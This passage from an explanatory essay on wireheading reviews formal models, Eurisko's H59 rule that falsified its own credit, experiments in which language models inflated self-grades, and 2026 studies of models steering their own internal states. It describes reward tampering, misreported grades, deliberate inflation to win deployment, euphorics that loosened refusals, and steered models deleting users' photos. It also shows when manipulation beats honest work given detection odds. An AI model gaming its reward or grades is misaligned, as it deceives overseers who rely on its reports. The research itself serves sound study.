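| Only its present work goals | 10 | 0 |
| Mood with weight *w*, work with weight 1 − *w* | 10 | 100*w* |

The mind makes the edit if it values only its future mood and refuses if it values only its work. If it values both, it makes the edit whenever *w*, the fraction of weight it gives to mood, is greater than 0.1. It would therefore give up work entirely even if work mattered eight times as much to it as mood.

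This mind foresees the consequences perfectly and judges them by its current weights, as a realistic agent does. It wireheads because good mood is one of its current goals and the edit would raise its mood so much. In general, if the edit raises mood to *M*, the mind accepts when *w* is greater than 1/*M*. If mood can reach 1,000, a weight just over a thousandth is enough. This is an argument for capping mood.

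The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold, because both streams of value are steady and permanent. The discount factor does matter if the edit shortens the mind's life. A mind that cared only about mood would accept two steps of bliss followed by death, because they are worth 10 + 9 = 19 and its unedited life is worth only 10. A mind with *w* = 0.2 would accept only if the bliss lasted at least seven steps. The rats that starved beside their food presumably didn't calculate this, but discounting this steep would give even a mind with perfect foresight a reason to trade its life for brief bliss.

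In the example, if the mind can also split its time and spend a share *x* of it in the edited state, its value per step is 1 + (10*w* − 1)*x*. This is a straight line, so the best choice is all of the time or none of it. Partial use becomes the best choice if each extra unit of mood adds less value than the last and each extra unit of lost work takes away more. For example, if the mind instead values the square roots of its average mood and average work, with *w* = 0.2, it does best to spend about 29% of its time in the edited state. Whether a mind like this collapses therefore depends on how quickly extra mood loses value for it, as well as on how much it cares about mood at the start.

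### Learners that only repeat what worked

Realistic agents refuse to wirehead because they can forecast. The simplest reinforcement learners forecast nothing. They act, and if reward follows, they become more likely to act in the same way again. A common rule for this is

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *r* · ∇log *π*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the probability of the action the learner has just taken, *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers that determine this probability, *r* is the reward that followed, and *α* sets the size of the change. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to adjust *θ* to make the action more likely.

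A learner that follows this rule has none of the protection that Everitt and colleagues proved for realistic agents. If it happens to press a button that gives reward directly, the rule makes it more likely to press again, and the learner never compares the result with its goals. The rats at the lever may have been in a similar position. But the rule has no term for the reward of actions the learner has never tried, so a button's reward, however large, has no effect on a learner that has never pressed it.

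In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) bases a reply to the collapse argument on this second point. He argues that reward mostly strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, whereas many people assume that a learner trained on reward will come to seek reward. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the robot is probably processing information about trash when the reward arrives, so it learns to notice trash and pick it up. If it later works out what the button does, the discovery gives it no reason to want the button, because its thoughts about the button have never been reinforced. By then it also judges the future by its present goals, as a realistic agent does, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser and leave the trash lying around.

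Turner thinks this is why people don't usually wirehead. They learn to care about things like dogs, and wireheading would make them stop.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself, in reply to the common objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training cannot distinguish a learner that wants reward from one that wants red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Mathematical proofs that some learning methods reach the best possible policy don't settle the question, because they typically assume that the learner explores everything, which for a person would eventually include trying cocaine, even if that required travelling across the world.

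Turner's argument has limits, most of which he states himself. It covers only learners that use rules like the one above and do not plan with a model of the world. AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, would still wirehead. So might a learner that found the button before it had learned to care about anything else, and Turner advises keeping the button away from a learner until it can understand the effects. If a learner is already thinking about reward when the reward arrives, the reward will strengthen those thoughts. That is a particular concern for language models, which have been trained on a lot of text about reward before this kind of training begins. Turner said he had not yet analysed their case, and experiments in which such models grade their own work are a more direct test.

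He also concedes that people care about the signal to some extent. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gives no pleasure. If he is right, people put a weight well above zero on mood. This is a problem for his account of why people don't wirehead, because the worked example shows that a modest weight is enough to lead someone to wirehead if the device is good. Part of the explanation may be that no existing drug comes close to being that good.

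### Minds with mixed and changing motives

The devices in these models have none of the drawbacks of real drugs. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues ask readers to imagine an implant that makes every moment ecstatic and profoundly beautiful, but switches off long enough for its owner to eat and stay healthy. Someone who judges the implant by their current goals will refuse it, because they would stop caring about those goals once they had it, while someone who adds up future rewards will accept.

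Herd and colleagues think that people decide in both ways. People picture the consequences of some decisions, which takes a lot of computation, and for others they rely on a much faster learned sense of what has been rewarding in the past. This learned sense can also influence careful decisions. Most people have found new pleasures before, so the idea of a new source of pleasure now attracts them. When they picture a future with the implant, that idea makes the future look good by their current standards. A humanlike mind is therefore only partly a realistic agent. It can foresee what an edit would do and judge it by its present values, but those values already include a liking for what the edit offers.

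Its values also change without any deliberate edit. Herd and colleagues, like Silverstein, hold that people come to value things such as money for their own sake because those things have reliably led to reward. The same process could change the weight a mind puts on mood. Suppose the mind in the worked example starts with *w* = 0.05, so that it would refuse the full edit. It can also take a mild dose that raises its mood from 1 to 2 without affecting its work, so each dose looks like pure gain. But if each dose also raises *w* by 0.01, after seven doses *w* is 0.12 and the mind prefers the full edit. By its original weights, this whole course is worth about 7.9, compared with 10 for never starting. The mind would stop in time if it foresaw the drift, but not if it judged only the next dose.

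A mind can disagree with its later self even when its values stay the same. Hibbard's proof needs a constant discount factor, but in the formula that Peisker and colleagues used, *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), the rate of discounting changes with the delay. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and a person can have a pleasure worth 20 one day before a piece of work worth 30. Ten days before the pleasure, it is worth 20/11, or about 1.8, and the work is worth 30/12 = 2.5, so the person plans to work. On the day of the pleasure, it is worth 20 and the work only 15, so they now prefer the pleasure. Portenoy's patient may have had a conflict of this kind when she demanded her stimulator back, though a craving that came and went would explain her behaviour just as well.

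Giving a machine fixed goals is one way to prevent drift, but Herd and colleagues warn that it makes another problem worse, because the machine's understanding of the world will still change. A machine told to make people happy might at first do so in conventional ways, then conclude that forcing heroin on them fits its instructions better. The same looseness that lets people's motives drift partly protects them from this. For example, Christians who lose their faith often still believe in helping the poor, because they have come to value it for its own sake.

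Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which learned reward guides what the machine thinks about, but before any action as serious as editing its own motives, the machine must fully forecast the consequences and judge them by its present goals. This would save a lot of computation, but the forecast still depends on what the machine thinks about. If thinking about the benefits of an edit is more rewarding than thinking about its costs, the machine may examine the benefits in detail, barely consider the costs, and approve the edit even though it is judging by its present goals.

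## Programs that set their own scores: Eurisko and self-grading language models

Agents in mathematical models work out the consequences of wireheading before choosing or refusing it, but real programs have inflated their own scores without any such reasoning. The best-known case is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Lenat wanted it to discover new concepts in fields such as mathematics and chip design, as well as new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search.

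Lenat let Eurisko change its own rules because of a problem with his earlier program, AM, whose rules were fixed. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts among AM's discoveries fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as it moved from set theory into arithmetic. Lenat decided that AM's rules no longer suited the subject matter. In Eurisko, each rule was a record that other rules could examine, copy and rewrite.

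### How a rule earned its worth

Eurisko gave each of its concepts and rules a worth between 0 and 1,000 (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). The energy gun, a weapon in the space-war game Traveller, had two scores. One measured how useful energy guns were to a fleet. It fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that thick armour made ships immune to them. The other measured how useful the energy-gun record had been to Eurisko's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program compared the gun with other weapons and learned little. The first score depended on who won the battles, but the second depended on Eurisko's records of its own work, which its rules could write to.

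A rule with a high worth had more influence. Lenat (1981) logged one night's run, in which a rule called H1 set the priority of a task it proposed by averaging its own worth with that of the concept to be studied. Another rule deleted records whose worth had fallen to 175 or less. Each task listed the rules that deserved credit for it. Worth was a field like any other. That night Eurisko made two variants of one concept, picked the worth field at random to alter, and changed it from 300 to 26 in one and 283 in the other.

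Eurisko once changed an AND to an OR in the conditions of a rule called H12. The new version passed a preliminary relevance test much more often than the original, but it was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko detected this, eliminated the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake.

### The rule that credited itself

H59 was one of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, and it quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture had a high worth. Johnson writes that the rule had, in effect, "learned how to cheat" and did nothing else of use.

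The rule needed less cunning than that phrase suggests. Eurisko produced many rules and favoured those with high worth, so it would strongly favour any rule that took a share of the credit for every good find. The check that removed the bad version of H12 relied on accurate records, and H59 falsified them.

H59 probably had few good heuristics to compete with. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say that discovering new heuristics proved much harder than expected. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered roughly a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics. Adding a name to a list takes no insight into mathematics, which may be why such a rule appeared so early.

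Eurisko is more famous for winning the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982, with fleets that exploited loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This was not wireheading, because Lenat wanted to win the tournament and the ships helped him do it. H59, by contrast, raised its own score without improving any fleet, theorem or circuit.

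### Why ordinary safeguards failed

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. If he had added a check that removed a rule's name from discoveries it had not made, a rule that happened to disable the check could have collected more credit than one that left it alone. The same selection that favoured H59 would then have favoured disabling the check. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. He describes this solution in one sentence and does not report how well it worked.

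Lenat was a safeguard too. After about every 12 hours of running, he removed rules he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He was likely to notice a rule with a nearly perfect score that nobody could explain. If Eurisko had run unattended for months, H59 might have gone on drawing credit away from useful rules.

Eurisko also damaged itself by accident, as the ignorant agents in the formal models might. Its attempts to modify its control code always led to bugs. In one experiment, it produced a rule that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that rule was also machine-written, and it was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

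The evidence for the H59 story is Lenat's own account and Johnson's retelling. White_Flame notes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that few people saw the programs firsthand and that the papers about them left out technical details. White_Flame found the code in a public archive in late 2023, after Lenat's death, and another programmer has since run Eurisko with almost no changes. Researchers should now be able to test how often rules like H59 arise.

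### When manipulating the reward beats doing the task

Language models increasingly judge their own work. In a training method called Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and the criticism helps produce new training data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines the extreme case, in which the model's grade for its own answer is its reward.

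The paper begins with a proof about an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent can always take an action that manipulates the measurement and yields a reward of exactly 1. If it works on the task instead, its expected reward is at most *r*, which is less than 1. With a discount factor *γ*, manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − *γ*), and no policy can do better. Working on the task for one step and then behaving optimally is worth at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The difference is at least

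1/(1 − *γ*) − *r* − *γ*/(1 − *γ*) = 1 − *r*

which is always positive. If *γ* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.6, for instance, manipulating throughout is worth 10, and one step of honest work followed by manipulation is worth 9.6. The discount factor cancels out, so a more patient agent has the same reason to manipulate.

This calculation resembles the one for the delusion box, except that the agent is certain the manipulation works. It also assumes that manipulation never has consequences. Suppose instead that someone notices each manipulation with probability *c* and then cuts off all future reward. Manipulating at every step is then worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *c*)), while honest work at every step is worth *r*/(1 − *γ*), or 6 in the example. Honest work is better once *c* exceeds about 7.4%. Inspections like Lenat's could therefore deter an agent that foresaw them, but they can only remove a rule like H59,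 which has no ability to predict them.

When a language model grades itself, each action consists of an answer and a grade. If the grade is the reward, a nonsensical answer graded 1 gets more reward than a fairly good answer honestly graded 0.6. The proof shows only that this policy gets the most reward. The researchers separately tested whether a real model would learn it.

### Training models on their own grades

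The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

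The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the model did not grade itself, and its reward was the true score. In Honest, the model answered and then graded its answer, but its reward was still the true score. Selfgrade used the same two-step prompt as Honest, except that the model's grade became its reward. The table gives grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average true score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

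| Condition | What set the reward | Inflation on summaries | Inflation on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | True score | No self-grade | No self-grade |
| Honest | True score | About 0.55 | Near zero or negative |
| Selfgrade | Self-grade | About 0.92 | About 0.20 |

On arithmetic, inflation was substantial in Selfgrade and near zero or negative in Honest. The effect was clearest in Llama's summaries. In Control, where the model was trained on true scores, its reward and true score were both about 0.20. In Selfgrade, the reward it gave itself rose to about 0.95, while its true score was only about 0.05.

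The researchers suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. The proof offers a simpler explanation. The advantage of manipulation is 1 − *r*, and true scores on summaries were low, so there was more to gain from a false grade. ROUGE also exaggerates the inflation because it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, so some of the apparent overconfidence may be reasonable disagreement with ROUGE.

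Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that a capable model may treat wireheading and doing the task as two sources of reward that add together. But in Selfgrade a correct answer earned nothing unless it led the model to give a higher grade, so Mistral may just have kept some of the arithmetic it already knew.

### Why separating grade from reward helped

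The training method made an action more likely when its reward exceeded a running average of recent rewards, and less likely when it fell short. Suppose a model in Selfgrade has recently averaged 0.7. If it now gives itself 0.9, the update strengthens both the answer and the grade, and if it gives itself 0.5, the update weakens both. High grades therefore become more common, but nothing in the process pushes bad answers to improve. As the average rises, a grade has to be higher to be strengthened. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, rewards barely differ from the average and learning almost stops.

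In the Honest condition, an answer with a true score of 0.2 earned 0.2 whether the model had graded it 0.1 or 0.9. Training therefore did not consistently push the grades up, and most of the inflation seen in Selfgrade on film reviews and arithmetic was absent. Because the two conditions used the same prompt, the extra inflation in Selfgrade must have come from the grade's control over the reward, not from self-grading itself.

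The separation worked less well on summaries, where inflation was still about 0.55, or three-fifths of its level in Selfgrade. Honest stopped rewarding high grades but did not reward accurate ones, so a model that started out overconfident could stay that way. Correcting the remaining overconfidence would take a further change, such as a penalty for grades that differ from the true score.

### High scores without a desire for them

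Eurisko kept or deleted whole rules, while training changed the language models a little at a time. In both cases, a direct way to produce high scores appeared, and a process that favoured high scores made it more common. Neither case requires a system that feels pleasure, or one that understands what the score is for and decides to pursue it. This weakens the case that the second premise of the collapse argument, that the mind values the signal itself, is a necessary condition. A mind might sincerely care about its work and still become worse at it if some process keeps reinforcing whatever raises its score.

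The self-grading results are compatible with Turner's view that reward need not create a desire for reward. Unlike his robot, which might never try its reward button, a model in Selfgrade had to give a grade in every round, and it learned to give high ones. Researchers could test whether it had also learned to want reward by seeing if it would use an unfamiliar way to get it.

H59's score went up, but Eurisko as a whole got worse information about which of its rules were useful. Similarly, in a mind made of many competing parts, one part could take over the reward signal at the expense of the others, even if the mind as a whole would have rejected the change. Such wireheading is self-administered only in a loose sense, because the mind carries out the change without choosing it.

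### Models that have a reason to inflate

A more capable model could inflate its own grades deliberately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* warns that a model aware of its situation might realise that people use its grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it. It would then have a motive to give itself high grades even if they had no effect on its current reward. Separating grades from reward therefore removes the training pressure to inflate them, but not this motive.

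The experiment did not test this possibility. Its models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the only manipulation available to them was writing down a high number. The researchers say that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might exploit self-grading more subtly. A direct test would keep the reward independent of the grade, tell some models that high grades lead to deployment, and check whether those models graded themselves more generously than others.

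The researchers also mention that grades could influence which answers become future training data. Grades might then become inflated even if the model had no motive to inflate them. If developers trained the next version only on answers the model graded highly, they would tend to select the answers it was most overconfident about. The grade would still affect what the model learned, but more slowly than when it was the reward.

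## Language models given control of their own internal states

The self-grading models could raise their reward only by writing down a higher number. In 2026, researchers gave other language models tools to change their own internal activity while running, a closer parallel to Rick and Iran's mood organ.

Most of these experiments use activation steering. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on passages that depict some state, such as contentment, and on passages that depict the opposite state or none. They average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model reads new text shifts its processing, and usually its words,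 towards that state. Steering is more like a drug than like training, because it doesn't change the model's permanent settings.

For example, Berg and Kaiser made a vector for valence from 224 short passages about good states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and 224 about bad ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They then removed the ten main ways in which neutral passages differ from one another, since these have little to do with mood. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the vector, steering at dose *d* replaces *h* with

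*h* + *d* · *ρ* · *R* · *v*/‖*v*‖

where *R* is the typical size of an activation and *ρ* is the strongest push the model can take while still writing coherently. For OLMo-2-32B, the open model they studied most, *ρ* is 0.3. A full positive dose (*d* = 1) therefore adds a pattern about 30% as large as a typical activation, and a full negative dose (*d* = −1) subtracts it.

### Forty states to choose from

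*Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026) comes closest to letting a model freely control its own states. Sid Black and Joseph Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a library of 40 steering vectors. The vectors covered moods (blissful, melancholic), ways of thinking (focused, dissociated), real drugs (caffeine, fentanyl), fictional drugs (soma, from *Brave New World*) and oddities such as goblins. The models could use one tool to take any of these at a dose they chose and another to clear all effects. In free play, their only task was to explore. In a placebo version, the tools did nothing, so any difference between the versions had to come from the steering and not from the names.

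Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both chose the creative, focused and curious vectors about twice as often as any other. One would expect an assistant to like these words, and a model choosing a vector for the first time has only its name to go on. Its choices after a dose are more informative. Negative vectors made up roughly three times as large a share of Qwen3-8B's choices with real steering as with placebo, a difference much too large to be chance, while Qwen3-32B's choices hardly changed. Qwen3-8B also took repeat doses far more often than Qwen3-32B, and it increased its dose of melancholic by more than its doses of several pleasant vectors.

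Black and Bloom don't know why the model chose these states. They suggest that it may have preferred them, or may have been testing how good and bad vectors cancel out, and that it may have repeated some doses only because the first was too weak. There is a little evidence of cancelling. After taking anhedonic (unable to feel pleasure), the models took blissful next 3.8 times as often as usual, but this happened only ten times. A more mundane explanation is that steering towards melancholy makes gloomy words more likely, including the name of a gloomy vector. The model would then keep returning to melancholic without liking it, much as a rat can keep pressing a lever that stimulates its brain without enjoying the stimulation.

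In early runs, the models often took such high doses of steering that they could no longer call the tool that cleared it. They got stuck repeating themselves, sometimes in distressing ways, so Black and Bloom added a monitor, which they called a "trip sitter". It cleared the steering the first time a model's writing broke down and ended the session the second time.

The overdoses separate two premises of the collapse argument, that the mind values the signal and that nothing stops it in time. A model that picked a huge dose out of curiosity would be just as stuck as one that craved it. The clearing tool was a poor safeguard because the model had to use it with the same processing that the overdose had scrambled. Iran's timer and the monitor both worked without help from the mind they were protecting.

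### Ordinary tasks and frustrating ones

Besides letting the models steer themselves in free play, Black and Bloom gave them school-level maths problems with a smaller set of vectors, mostly ones meant to help with work. In about a thousand runs in which steering was optional, neither model used it. When the instructions required steering, Qwen3-32B still got 82–84% of the problems right, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as 42 percentage points, so not steering was the better way to get correct answers.

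The models used the tools more when the work went badly. In a second test, a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, even correct ones, and some of the problems were impossible. The user's tone made the biggest difference to how often Qwen3-8B steered itself. It did so in around 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive and in up to 68% when the user was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B stayed below 10% whatever the tone.

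Black and Bloom call this self-medication. But the models still mostly chose the focused and creative vectors, and a model that has just learned its answer is wrong has good reason to try anything that might improve the next one. That isn't wireheading, any more than drinking coffee before going back to a hard problem is. Qwen3-8B's other choices are better evidence of self-medication. Its second most common choice was dumbed_down, which it almost never took in free play, and it also took ego_death fairly often. Neither should help with maths. But the smaller menu may explain part of the change, and the models rarely gave a reason before choosing.

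Black and Bloom did most of this work in two or three days at a hackathon and warn that parts of it are rough. A group led by Sauers had earlier given a similar tool to another model, Kimi K2. Taken at face value, the results show that the two models ignored the dial when work was going normally, and that one of them often used it when nothing it did was good enough. Their use was partial and depended on circumstances, as it was for the rats that had food and current available all day.

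### Leaving a bad state without seeking a good one

The models could tell what to expect from the names of Black and Bloom's vectors. Berg and Kaiser avoided this by giving OLMo-2-32B a tool whose effect they did not explain. Each conversation began with two ordinary turns. In the next two, an operator announced an "adjustment" to the model's processing and applied the valence vector at some dose. The operator then cleared it and gave the model three tools. One applied the adjustment to the next reply at a strength the model could set, one cleared it from the next reply, and one recorded a note. Eight more turns followed, the first without steering. From the second onwards, the researchers imposed the adjustment again unless the model overrode it.

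The model removed full-strength negative steering on about 35% of the turns on which the steering was active, and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It removed positive steering on only 4–5% of turns. An assistant that tries to work normally might naturally clear any strange adjustment, so the researchers also tested steering of the same size in random directions. The model removed this on about 7% of turns, so a general tendency to clear adjustments explains only a small part of the 35%.

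Self-administration was much weaker. After a full positive dose, the model applied the adjustment to itself at the first opportunity in 27 of 200 conversations (13.5%). When it had not yet experienced the adjustment, it tried the tool in 20 of 200 (10%), presumably to find out what it did. That difference could easily be chance. The rate after a positive dose was also higher than the 6.5% for random directions, so the model may have had a slight preference for the positive state, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. But the model showed nothing like the compulsive self-stimulation of Portenoy's patient or the hungriest rats.

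In Argonov's terms, OLMo-2-32B came closer to keeping its comfort from going negative than to maximising it, but not very consistently, since it left full negative steering in place on nearly two-thirds of turns. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the model's unsteered writing was already mildly cheerful in another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments. Positive steering may therefore have had less room to raise its comfort than negative steering had to lower it.

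The model may also have been fixing its writing rather than its mood. Negative steering makes a model write gloomy text, and an assistant that can read its own reply has a reason to remove the steering even if the state itself doesn't matter to it. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In the main experiments, the model wrote descriptions of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without any steering. The researchers then had it reread the conversation and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and consults them later, so the steering left a trace in those results even though the visible text stayed the same. The researchers then turned the steering off and had the model choose a zone. In one session, positive steering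 raised the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplied the odds by about 5.8. Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect.

This shows that hidden valence can guide choice, but not that the model cares about its own state. The same steered passages moved the model's choice by about as much when they described a visit by someone called Maya. The model also predicted that a third person, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the one with the positive trace. The trace seems to have made the zone attractive to anyone, whereas the second premise of the collapse argument requires a mind that values its own signal.

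Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different points in training. They found that the effect was small in the raw model and grew mainly during preference optimisation, when developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The valence pattern existed before this stage and hardly changed during it. Training added the link between the pattern and choice, so different training might produce a different asymmetry, or none.

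### Inputs optimised to please

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for inputs that a model would like as much as possible, which they called euphorics. The model could accept a euphoric but did not make it or edit anything inside itself, so this is further from self-administration than the tools were.

They first needed a measure of what models like. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains, they showed 56 models pairs of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such answers they estimated an average value *μ* and a spread *σ* for each conversation. In a model of this type, the probability of preferring A to B is

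*P* = Φ( (*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the resulting scale, help with coding scored +0.70 and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63. If both spreads were 1, the model would prefer the coding session about 95% of the time.

The researchers then optimized text and the pixels of small images to score as high as possible, producing inputs called euphorics. One text euphoric, for the model Qwen 2.5 72B, is a list of comforts that begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze". The images look like noise to people, but models describe kittens and smiling faces in them. In contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Ren and colleagues trained the euphorics only on comparisons, but the euphorics also raised the models' happiness ratings and made their replies more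 cheerful, without making the models less capable.

In the test most like a rat pressing a lever, a model chose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a blog post by theposthumanist, describes the options as doors in a multi-armed bandit, where a player learns by trial which option gives the most reward. According to Fortune (2026), the models came to choose the euphoric option most of the time, and models that had received euphorics became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if someone promised them more euphorics.

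The repeated choices are weak evidence for what Fortune calls a human-like level of addiction. The researchers had optimised the euphoric to win comparisons, so a model that learned where it was would be expected to choose it. Nothing suggests that the model gave up anything to get it, whereas the starving rats gave up food. The effect on refusals is more serious because the model broke a rule it otherwise kept. However, a model that becomes more compliant in general could produce the same result, so the evidence of craving would be better if promises of a euphoric increased compliance more than promises of some other reward.

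It is also unclear how far the scale measures a state the model is in. Williams points out that across 42 models, the correlation between these comparisons and the models' happiness ratings averaged only 0.47, although agreement rose in more capable models. A model could rank the conversations by judging which would please a helpful assistant, even if none of them had pleased the model itself. The models read the conversations afterwards, but this is a weaker objection than it would be for a person, because a language model always accesses its earlier turns through a record of the text.

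### Buttons for models steered towards pain

If models are more inclined to leave bad states than to seek good ones, they might give up a lot to escape a very bad one. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a steering vector for pain from 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain and 100 about things that resemble it, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They found a direction for pain in all 25 open models they examined. They ran the behavioural tests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with about 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

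The larger released models mostly refused to engage with the task and said that an AI feels no pain. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all three on 1,684 examples that removed this reply without mentioning buttons or pain. Each model then chose between two buttons, and in some trials a button offered relief with a drawback. On 55% of first choices, the steered 32B model chose a button that would relieve its pain but delete the user's poems and photos of their children. It never did so without steering. This looks like a desperate attempt to escape, and the researchers said in an earlier title of the paper that models "act to relieve" the harm.

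Later control experiments contradicted that interpretation. The table shows the 32B model's first choices. An inert switch is a button connected to nothing, and the random column shows the results of steering of the same size in meaningless directions.

| Button chosen | Alternative | Pain | Random | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves your pain | Inert switch | 56% | 81% | 86% |
| Relieves your pain but deletes the photos | Inert switch | 55% | 15% | 0% |
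| Deletes the photos | Inert switch | 75% | 13% | 0% |
| Deletes the photos | Turns on a desk lamp | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Deletes the photos | Deletes the user's spam | 94% | 19% | 0% |
| Deletes the model's own weights | Inert switch | 75% | 21% | 5% |

When steered towards pain, the model pressed a free relief button less often, whereas a model that wanted relief should have pressed it more often. It also chose to delete the photos more often when the button offered nothing in return, so it can't have been deleting them for relief. The results with the lamp and the spam folder rule out a simple liking for buttons that do something. The steering seems to have removed the model's usual avoidance of harm, including harm to itself.

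Fine-tuning involves random choices, so the effect could have been an accident of one run. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with two other random seeds, the models still chose the button that only deleted the photos 59 and 47 percentage points more often than under random steering. An independent replication also concluded that the steered choices were not attempts at relief. The fine-tuned models may still differ from the released ones, and the harmful choices appeared only in a narrow range of steering strengths. At half strength, most choices were close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first.

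The model also showed no clear preference for harm. When asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without, so the steering had damaged something narrower than general competence. This makes the damage harder to notice. A mind that edited its own mood might find its memory and arithmetic intact and miss that it had stopped avoiding harm.

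### The painkiller test

Animal researchers can test more directly whether a state is bad for an animal by offering it a painkiller. Lame chickens choose to take an analgesic, and arthritic rats give themselves opiates. Patients given a placebo after an operation ask for additional pain relief more often than those given an effective drug. The pattern is convincing because demand for relief rises with the pain and falls once the treatment succeeds.

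Tagliabue and colleagues modelled their buttons on these studies and included a sham. The first press of the real relief button switched the steering off, while the first press of the sham did nothing. On the buttons that combined relief with harm, the 32B and 72B models pressed again in 24–72% of trials after real relief and in 88–97% after sham relief, a pattern that resembled the patients' results. But in the 32B model, the gap between real and sham relief was almost as large when the researchers steered it in random directions (52 percentage points) as when they steered it towards pain (58 points). This model's repeated pressing therefore depended on whether any steering was on, not on whether it was in pain.

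In another test, a button with no description reduced the steering a little with each press. The model pressed it on 4.2 of 10 turns when steered toward pain, 4.7 when steered in a random direction and 5.0 with no steering. The model may not have been seeking relief, or it may have been unable to tell that the button provided any. Its only feedback was the word "Done", and everything it had read under steering still carried its effects.

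In a convincing painkiller test for a language model, researchers would first check that the model can detect the change to its internal state. They would then offer it an unlabelled tool that weakens the bad state, and secretly replace the tool with a dud in some trials. If the state is bad for the model, it should use the working tool more as the state gets stronger, keep looking for relief when it has the dud, and do neither when the steering is equally strong but meaningless. It should also give up something it normally values for relief, such as points on a task, but not everything. Berg and Kaiser's experiment met part of this standard, because removal rose with the negative dose and exceeded removal of random steering, but the model didn't have to give up anything to remove the steering.

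Tagliabue and colleagues ran Berg and Kaiser's procedure with the pain vector on the same model, OLMo-2-32B. The model called the clearing tool on 2–5% of turns, compared with 7–9% for random directions and 21–35% for negative valence in earlier runs. So the asymmetry between leaving bad states and seeking good ones does not hold for every bad state.

One explanation is that the pain vector captures a passive kind of suffering. Models steered with it write that they are worthless, failures and unloved, and they hardly mention the body. Animals in pain they can't escape sometimes stop trying to get away, even when a way out appears. The other explanation is that the vector just disrupts the model's decisions. In either case, models mostly fail to leave this state even when they have a working exit, as Rick feared Iran would fail to leave her despair.

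### What models can report about their states

Doctors can change the voltage and ask a human patient how it feels. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tried the equivalent with the pain vector. He steered models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing. Because steering alters what a model writes, he also asked each question with only the altered text in view and the steering trace removed. Answers would be evidence of introspection only if they went beyond those given in this text-only version.

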